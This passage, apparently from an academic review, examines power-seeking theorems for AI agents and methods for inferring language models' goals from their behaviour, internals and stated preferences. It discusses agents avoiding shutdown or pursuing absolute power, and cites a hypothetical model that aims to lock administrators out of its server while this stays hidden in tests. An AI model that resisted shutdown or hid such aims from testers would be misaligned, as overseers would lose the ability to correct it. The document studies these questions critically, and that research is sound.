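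*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to agents that don't behave optimally. In its version of Pac-Man, the player can go left and die, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose dying has utility 10 and the two fruits have 5 and 0. Swapping the utility of dying with that of either fruit produces a function on which surviving is best, so at least twice as many of the rearranged functions favour survival as favour dying. This argument doesn't require the agent to maximise anything. It also works for an agent that has a setting from 1 to 6 and dies only if the setting is 1, but not for an agent that goes left whatever its settings.

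This makes the theorem very general but some of its conclusions easy to reach. Turner and Tadepalli apply it to the opening move of another game, Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has five possible actions. Most settings lead a retargetable agent to do something other than move down. The same is true of moving left or jumping, so the result gives us no reason to expect any particular move. A count is informative only if the more numerous options share something we care about, such as the agent's survival. Turner and Tadepalli also warn, as Levine does, that a trained agent may not pursue its training reward, so a result about most reward functions may not apply to most trained agents.

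Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows that the count is easy to reverse. He replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move among freely but never leave. Its states differ only in harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If most AI systems would in fact go there, we could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. More plausibly, a sophisticated system would regard all the dream states as much the same, so the number of states wouldn't predict what it will do. In that case, we can't conclude that it will avoid being switched off just because "off" is a single state.

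A defender of the theorem could answer that we aren't free to invent states. Engineers decide what information a system receives and how the system stores it, so the number of states it distinguishes is a matter of fact. This is a good answer to the charge that the count is arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the system is equally likely to value those states in any order.

Thorstad makes that objection with an example about himself. He can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If we swapped the two numbers, he would rob her. He could also blackmail or murder her, which he values even less. By the same arithmetic as in the cellar and studio example, 18 of the 24 ways of assigning his four values to the four acts would rank a crime highest. It doesn't follow that he was lucky to have the values he has, because the number of possible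 crimes played no part in forming them.

He adds that power could be useful to an agent that wouldn't do just anything to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict that AI systems would disempower humanity, we would need to show that their other values wouldn't restrain them in the same way.

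### Agents with random goals

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the rewards and discounts. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three possible outcomes, and he fixes the list of outcomes in advance. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is random in a way that is meant to represent our ignorance:

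- Any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as the same utilities in a different order.
- No range of utility functions has zero probability.
- The agent is almost certain not to be indifferent between all the outcomes.

Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about. If one choice keeps open every lottery that another does, and more, a random agent is more likely to make the first choice. If the first choice widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to make it. Often neither range includes the other, but one includes a relabelled copy of the other. The agent is then at least as likely to choose the larger range as the smaller one.

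But many choices can't be ranked in this way. Suppose there are four outcomes, and the agent can have either a veto or a boost. With the veto, it rules out one outcome and the other three become equally likely. With the boost, it gives one outcome a probability of ½ and each of the others 1/6.

| Agent | Expected utility of the veto | Expected utility of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
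| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We can't say which kind of power random agents will usually prefer until we know which kind of agent is more common. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict the choices of random agents under his three conditions alone.

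He thinks the results are more useful for agents that might gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that by its own standards, whether it is easy or hard to please. So if some AI systems will have a good chance of coming close to absolute power, most expected utility maximisers would find the prospect tempting unless the drawbacks were very large or they could do well without it. If AI systems will instead have many rivals, as even the most powerful people do now, the theorems may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

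These results depend on the fixed list of outcomes as much as Afriat's theorem depends on a fixed list of goods. For example, Tarsney argues that survival increases an agent's power, because a living agent could produce the same outcomes as a dead one by doing nothing. He admits that this is an idealisation. The argument requires "the agent is dead" and "the agent is alive but idle" to be the same outcome, but an agent that wanted to be switched off would treat them as different outcomes.

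If we count whole histories as outcomes, the two doors share no outcomes, because a history that begins with the robot entering the cellar can't also begin with it entering the studio. So neither door could keep open everything that the other does. We could still compare relabelled copies, but if both doors offer the same number of actions at every step, and chance plays no part, each door's range of histories is a copy of the other's, and the random agent is equally likely to choose either door. Tarsney leaves preferences about an agent's own actions for later work. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think it no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it.

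Tarsney stresses that he hasn't shown the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. Developers choose the training data and rewards, so we rarely know as little about the systems' goals as his conditions require.

### What kind of claim is each assumption?

Each of these assumptions rules out some behaviour, but they are different kinds of claim. Some could be norms about what an agent should want, others are plainly factual claims about what it does want, and one describes how little we know.

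| Assumption | What kind of claim is it? | What would support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the present state matters | A fact about some agents; as a norm it would condemn the author and the musician | Evidence that the agent acts the same way however it reached a state |
| Trivial differences don't make a new outcome | Either a norm or a fact | For the norm, an argument that the differences aren't worth caring about; for the fact, evidence that the agent ignores them |
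| The agent is not indifferent to everything | A fact, or part of what we mean by "agent" | Evidence that it gives up one thing to get another |
| Its wants stay the same between choices | A fact | Evidence that nothing has changed its goals, or that it protects them |
| Every reordering of its utilities is equally likely | A description of the observer's ignorance | Having no information about how it got its goals |

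If Broome is right that reason sometimes requires us to be indifferent between outcomes, we could criticise a robot that cared about television static, but we couldn't infer that nobody will build one. To predict how AI systems will behave, we would also have to show that capable systems tend to obey this requirement.

Yudkowsky tries to show this for the norm of consistency with his argument about avoidable losses, but the argument gives a system no reason to stop caring about history. A robot that wants to press the buttons in a certain order loses nothing by its own standards when it pays for the chance to do so.

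The assumption that an agent's wants stay the same has more support. Ngo notes that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, and people's wants do change. But like Omohundro, he expects very capable AI systems to protect their utility functions, because the systems would get less of what they now want if those functions changed. This is a reason to expect stable goals in systems that already have goals and understand what could change them.

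We still need to say what would make it true that a machine cares about the lights and not the buttons. In a comment on Grace's 2021 essay, Ngo said that nobody had yet explained which internal features of a machine count as its preferences. He compared utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points run out. We could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about cells or metabolism. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that such a score would still help greatly in deciding which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, but thought that people who use utilities to reason about AI design are more like the doctor designing the liver.

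Shah commented that Grace's argument works for systems that care about fairly simple things, but he questioned whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything.

Adam Shimi, another commenter, hoped to narrow the range of utility functions using what we know about how agents think. He said that a function that rewards exactly one history doesn't look like a goal. Ngo was doubtful, because early AI researchers had spent decades trying to match the concepts inside a mind to mathematical symbols and had failed badly.

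We don't always need a general theory of this kind, however. The programmers of a traditional chess engine can see from its code that it chooses moves by scoring positions, so they know which outcomes it distinguishes. Their description of an outcome must still include some of the game's history, because a player may claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time.

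## Can tests tell an inconsistent AI system from one with unusual ends?

Programmers write a scoring rule into a traditional chess engine, but nobody writes one into a language model, so researchers mostly have to infer its ends, if it has any, from its behaviour. This is difficult because they don't know how competent the model is either. Suppose an unfamiliar chess program loses every game within a few moves. It may be trying to win but playing badly, or it may be very good at losing on purpose.

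### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalised this difficulty as a theorem. Their paper is about machines that learn what people want by watching them, but the mathematics also applies to people watching machines. They divide an agent into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives a number to each action in each state. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all the agent's skill, habits and biases. The observer sees only the policy and has to work out both parts.

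For any reward function and any policy, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and simply produces the policy. So an observer who knows nothing about the planner can't rule out any reward function. Watching for longer doesn't help, because this result already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state.

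Three explanations are available for any policy at all:

| Planner | Reward function | The chess program that always loses |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in the policy, 0 for the rest | Wants to make exactly these moves, and makes them |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in the policy, 0 for the rest | Wants to avoid exactly these moves, and always makes them |
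| Follows the policy whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Wants nothing, and makes these moves anyway |

The top row is Shah's construction again. The middle row describes an agent that is fully anti-rational, and any explanation can be turned upside down in the same way. For a planner p, let −p be the planner that does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

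If we can explain an agent's behaviour by saying that it pursues certain ends well, we can also explain it by saying that it pursues the opposite ends as badly as possible.

### Does simplicity help?

The obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Call this length K, and let c be the length of a few lines of code.

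1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit the behaviour can get the policy by running one on the other. So K(policy) ≤ K(any explanation that fits) + c.
2. Anyone who has the policy can write down each explanation in the table by adding a few lines. So K(explanation in the table) ≤ K(policy) + c.
3. Therefore K(explanation in the table) ≤ K(any explanation that fits) + 2c.

The three explanations in the table are therefore about as simple as any explanation could be. Reversing an explanation takes only two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether the chess program's goal is to win or to lose.

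Someone could invent a programming language in which the right explanation was a single character, so Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which basic operations, such as adding a minus sign, take little code.

They also conjecture that the right explanation of a human being would be much longer than the ones in the table, partly because human errors are so particular. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for things, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include thousands of facts like this. People also disagree about which choices are errors. When psychologists asked people what was rational in the Allais choices, their answers differed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even if the conjecture is false,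 the problem of the minus signs remains.

Yet people judge each other's aims all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these assumptions normative, and compare the problem to Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

For someone who only wants to predict a machine, some of the assumptions may be ordinary facts. If engineers trained the chess program by rewarding wins, it is hard to see how the program could have learned to find the best move and then make the worst one. The engineers' training records would then be evidence against the anti-rational explanation, even though no move the program makes could be.

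### Assuming some competence

Nobody has since found a way to do without such assumptions, so researchers state them openly and estimate the rest from data. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had three language models play games with a scripted partner. In one game, each player gets ten tokens a round and decides how many to contribute. A contributed token returns less than one token to the giver but more than one to the two players together.

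A model that contributes little may give little weight to its partner's interests, or it may give them weight but plan only one round ahead. The researchers therefore estimated how much the model values its own money, its partner's money, equality and an environmental benefit, together with how short-sighted it is, how prone it is to repeat itself, and how often it makes mistakes. They acknowledge that less concern for the partner combined with better planning can explain the same behaviour as more concern combined with worse planning, and their method gives the range of combinations that fit.

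The central part of their choice rule makes the probability of an action proportional to

exp(β × the action's value)

When β is 0 the model chooses at random, and when β is large it nearly always takes the best action. A negative β would describe a player that favours the worst action, but the researchers allow only values of zero or more. They also presume that the models choose well and plan ahead, and drop this presumption only as far as the data require. Both assumptions are sensible, but the limit on β rules out the anti-rational planner before any games are examined.

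The ends we infer from a model's choices also depend on its beliefs. Suppose a model reads a patient's record and diagnoses heart disease. If it thinks the disease has a probability of p, the diagnosis makes sense only if a missed case is at least (1 − p)/p times as bad as a false alarm. That is four times as bad if p is 0.2, but only equally bad if p is 0.5. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, therefore asked models for their probabilities separately, then looked for the weights on the two errors that best explained the models' diagnoses.

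They compared each model's decisions with those implied by its stated probabilities and by estimates of how heavily it weighed missed cases, false alarms and referring the decision to somebody else. The agreement was substantial but imperfect. All the models were poor at describing the priorities that explained their decisions, and poor at adopting different ones when a user asked them to. A decision that doesn't fit could be a mistake, but the model might also have acted on a different probability from the one it stated, or had an aim besides avoiding errors and referrals.

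### A score for goal-directedness

Instead of asking which goal a system has, we could ask how much any given goal helps us predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, built a score on this idea. They imagine a mouse in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. To calculate how strongly its behaviour is directed at the cheese, they consider agents that succeed in getting it to various degrees and are otherwise as random as possible. They find the one that predicts the mouse best, and compare its predictions with those of a coin toss:

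score = average log probability under the best such agent − average log probability under random choice

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is an agent that does the same. The score is

(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

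A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that we could put a minus sign in front of its score. The sign would show that the mouse avoids cheese, but not whether it hates cheese or loves it and chooses the actions least likely to get it.

The measure avoids Shah's result by letting the researcher choose what the goal can be about and exclude the system's own actions. Suppose Shah's twitching robot has ten possible movements, one of which turns on a lamp. If goals can be about movements, constant twitching gets the maximum score of ln 10 ≈ 2.30. If goals can be only about the lamp, the one that best fits the robot's behaviour is keeping the room dark. But nine of the ten movements would do that, so an agent that wanted darkness and was otherwise random would twitch only one time in nine. The robot's score is then ln(1/9) − ln(1/10) ≈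 0.11. A result raises the score only to the extent that the system would have been unlikely to achieve it by accident.

The goal with the highest score can still be the wrong one. In a test on a small grid with a cliff along one edge, the researchers enlarged the target from one square to as many as four and used an optimal policy for each target. As the target grew, the score for the true goal fell because more policies did well at that goal. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares, as if reaching those were its only goal.

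### The maze without cheese

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) consider the maze with the cheese removed. No route is now better than any other, so a mouse that searches every corner for cheese scores zero, the same as a mouse that wanders about. They point out that zero is also the highest score any mouse could get in this maze, so we might equally say that every mouse in it is as cheese-directed as possible.

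MacDermott and colleagues can reply that a low score shows only a lack of evidence for a goal, which the system may still have, and that we should put the cheese back and watch again. That works for mice, but it is harder with one of Rajcic and Søgaard's own examples, a language model whose goal is to stop its administrators from accessing its server. This goal would not show in the model's behaviour in a test where nobody's access is at stake, and testers may be reluctant to create a situation in which the model could succeed.

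In another of their cases, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it turns. Its choice makes a difference if falling in from the left and falling in from the right are two outcomes, but not if they are one. We had to answer the same kind of question about Maurice's two ways of staying at home.

Their main objection is that tests can't settle how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese right now, or just to stop being hungry. We can test some of these possibilities by swapping the cheese or moving the mouse to another maze, but we can always add a further condition that we haven't tested. This matters less if we only need to predict behaviour in a few kinds of situation, since many of the finer descriptions will give the same predictions there.

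Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that there is no objective measure of goal-directedness. They think a score describes how well a researcher's model fits a system, not a property of the system, although they accept that it can be a useful tool. They seem right about the choice of variables, since nothing in the mouse's movements requires us to describe them in terms of cheese. But two researchers who agree on the variables will calculate the same score, and it could surprise them both.

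They also argue that the calculations become unmanageable when several agents respond to one another. A mouse that sees a rival walk away from the cheese, for example, has to decide whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. They would prefer to watch AI systems interact in realistic simulations without first defining the systems' goals. That would avoid some of the mathematics, but somebody would still have to decide which patterns to look for.

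### Looking inside

If behaviour fits too many goals, perhaps we should look for the goal in the system's internal states. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to tell from a system's internal activity alone whether it had learned from sparse or dense feedback. They took sparse feedback to be a mark of goal-directedness.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this can work in general. Two systems might pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, so a classifier that detects the goal in one could miss it in the other. What a system is looking for may also depend partly on its surroundings. For example, a mouse might have learned to look for something yellow in a maze where the only yellow thing is cheese. Similarly, an astronaut who sets off for the Evening Star is on her way to Venus, even if she doesn't know they are the same.

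Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about large language models, because the tasks only involved sorting artificial data points into two groups, and they accept that the classifier may have been the problem.

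### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that language models' preferences were more consistent than many people expected. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which the model would prefer. They asked each question in both orders and combined the answers.

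Since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and looked for the numbers that best fitted the answers:

P(model chooses x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. If two outcomes' averages differ by 1 and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose the one with the higher average about 76% of the time.

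In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Random choices between the outcomes in each pair would have produced cycles in 25% of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, and larger models came closer to valuing lotteries at their expected utility. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

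The models could have failed this test only because the researchers had decided what counted as an outcome. Suppose we count a parrot chosen over a kayak as a different outcome from a parrot chosen over a horse, as Herb would. The list then grows from 500 outcomes to 500 × 499 = 249,500. Each appears in only one comparison, so even a model that chose at random could not produce a cycle.

Passing the test is still informative, because a model whose preferences had nothing to do with the descriptions would be very unlikely to have so few cycles by chance. Failing is harder to interpret. A model with many cycles might be inconsistent, or its preferences might depend on a feature of the question that isn't on the list.

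Later studies have found similar levels of consistency. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to compare every pair from a list of 144 teaching scenarios ten times, making 102,960 comparisons. The model's preferences were transitive in 99.78% of the triples tested, and a utility model correctly predicted 92.79% of its preferences. This test was perhaps easier than it sounds, since a third of the scenarios applied a sound teaching principle and another third violated one. But GPT-5.1 was also consistent on questions that divided the 23 experts who helped design the test, such as whether an AI tutor should offer emotional support.

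Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. In larger models, the predictions came close to the utilities fitted directly to the models' choices, so these models contain information about how they will rank outcomes. But a probe can find information that a model doesn't use. To show that the model uses it, we would need to alter the activity and see whether the choices changed. We also can't use the probes to check whether the 500 outcomes were the right way to divide up the possibilities, because the probes were trained on the models' answers about those same outcomes.

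### A taste for the letter A

Some language models tend to pick whichever option is listed first, or whichever is listed second. A model that always answered "A" would behave like Shah's agent that chooses actions by their initial letter. It would choose letters consistently, but its choice between a parrot and a kayak would depend on which was listed first.

Mazeika and colleagues would count this model as indifferent between all the outcomes, because each would win half the time. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, would count it as incoherent. They gave 20 models a choice between two tasks and made them start on the one they chose. When the tasks were answering questions from the website Quora, more capable models had fewer cycles. The correlation was −0.67, or −0.60 after the researchers excluded models that strongly preferred one position. With professional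 tasks, such as the work of engineers and estate agents, the correlation after the same exclusion was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Part of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore be that fewer of the more capable models strongly prefer one position.

Wang and colleagues prefer not to exclude the biased models, because cycles are incoherent whatever causes them. That is true if we count only the tasks as outcomes. But the cause matters for predicting what a model will do next. A model that prefers the first position will take the first of any two things we offer it, while a model with circular preferences among tasks will choose the same task when we swap the order. A test can distinguish an inconsistent system from one with an unusual end here because somebody thought of that end and varied the feature it depends on.

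The same researchers used this method to find out why models avoid some long tasks. They offered models a choice between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as converting 20 temperatures or 40. A model that took the shorter version might dislike tedium or just dislike writing a lot. So they offered the same choice with creative jobs, such as inventing metaphors, and compared jobs that needed equally long answers. Models chose the shorter version more often when the job was tedious, and more capable models showed a larger difference. Length alone can't explain that, although some other difference between the two kinds of job might.

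### From answers to actions

Choosing between two options is also a lenient test, since the model only needs to get the order right. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate amounts of money instead. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for an umbrella and $20 for a hat, it should also estimate that $10 would compensate that person for swapping the umbrella for the hat. The researchers found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. The questions were about other people's preferences, though, so a model might answer them inconsistently and still have consistent preferences of its own.

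Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and found that the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This test still covers only what a model says it would choose, so it doesn't show whether the model's preferences affect anything apart from its answers.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work for what they said they preferred. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes highly and others near the bottom.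 A panel of other language models, which didn't know about the sponsor, judged the entries.

| What the researchers compared | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An instruction to make a strong effort, against none | 76.8% |
| Being called "world-class", against being called "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause, against no sponsor | 40.5% |

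The models could have written better entries, since they did so when told to try hard, but the prospect of a favoured outcome made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. They may not have believed in the sponsor, although they wrote worse entries when the cause was harmful. A simpler explanation is that a model can rank an outcome highly without having it as an end, like the person who wants a BMW but won't work for one. Zhou and Ackerman describe another study, by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

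Abels and colleagues found a similar gap. They had three models play games and also take 15 tests meant to measure things like generosity and concern for the environment. Ten of the tests were established, and the researchers designed the other five. On the tests, all three models valued a partner's money about as much as their own. In the games, they gave the partner's money a weight close to zero, and in the final rounds they earned more for themselves than the tests had predicted.

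Choices in one game were a better guide to choices in another. When Abels and colleagues fitted a model's preferences and errors in one game, the results helped to predict its choices in the other two. Even so, when they instructed the models to care only about the environment, the estimated weight on the environment averaged 0.99 in a game about avoiding a shared disaster but 0.42 in a game about a resource that players can exhaust. We could count the models as consistent by treating money in a questionnaire and money in a game as different outcomes, but then their questionnaire answers would give us no reason to expect any particular choices in the games.
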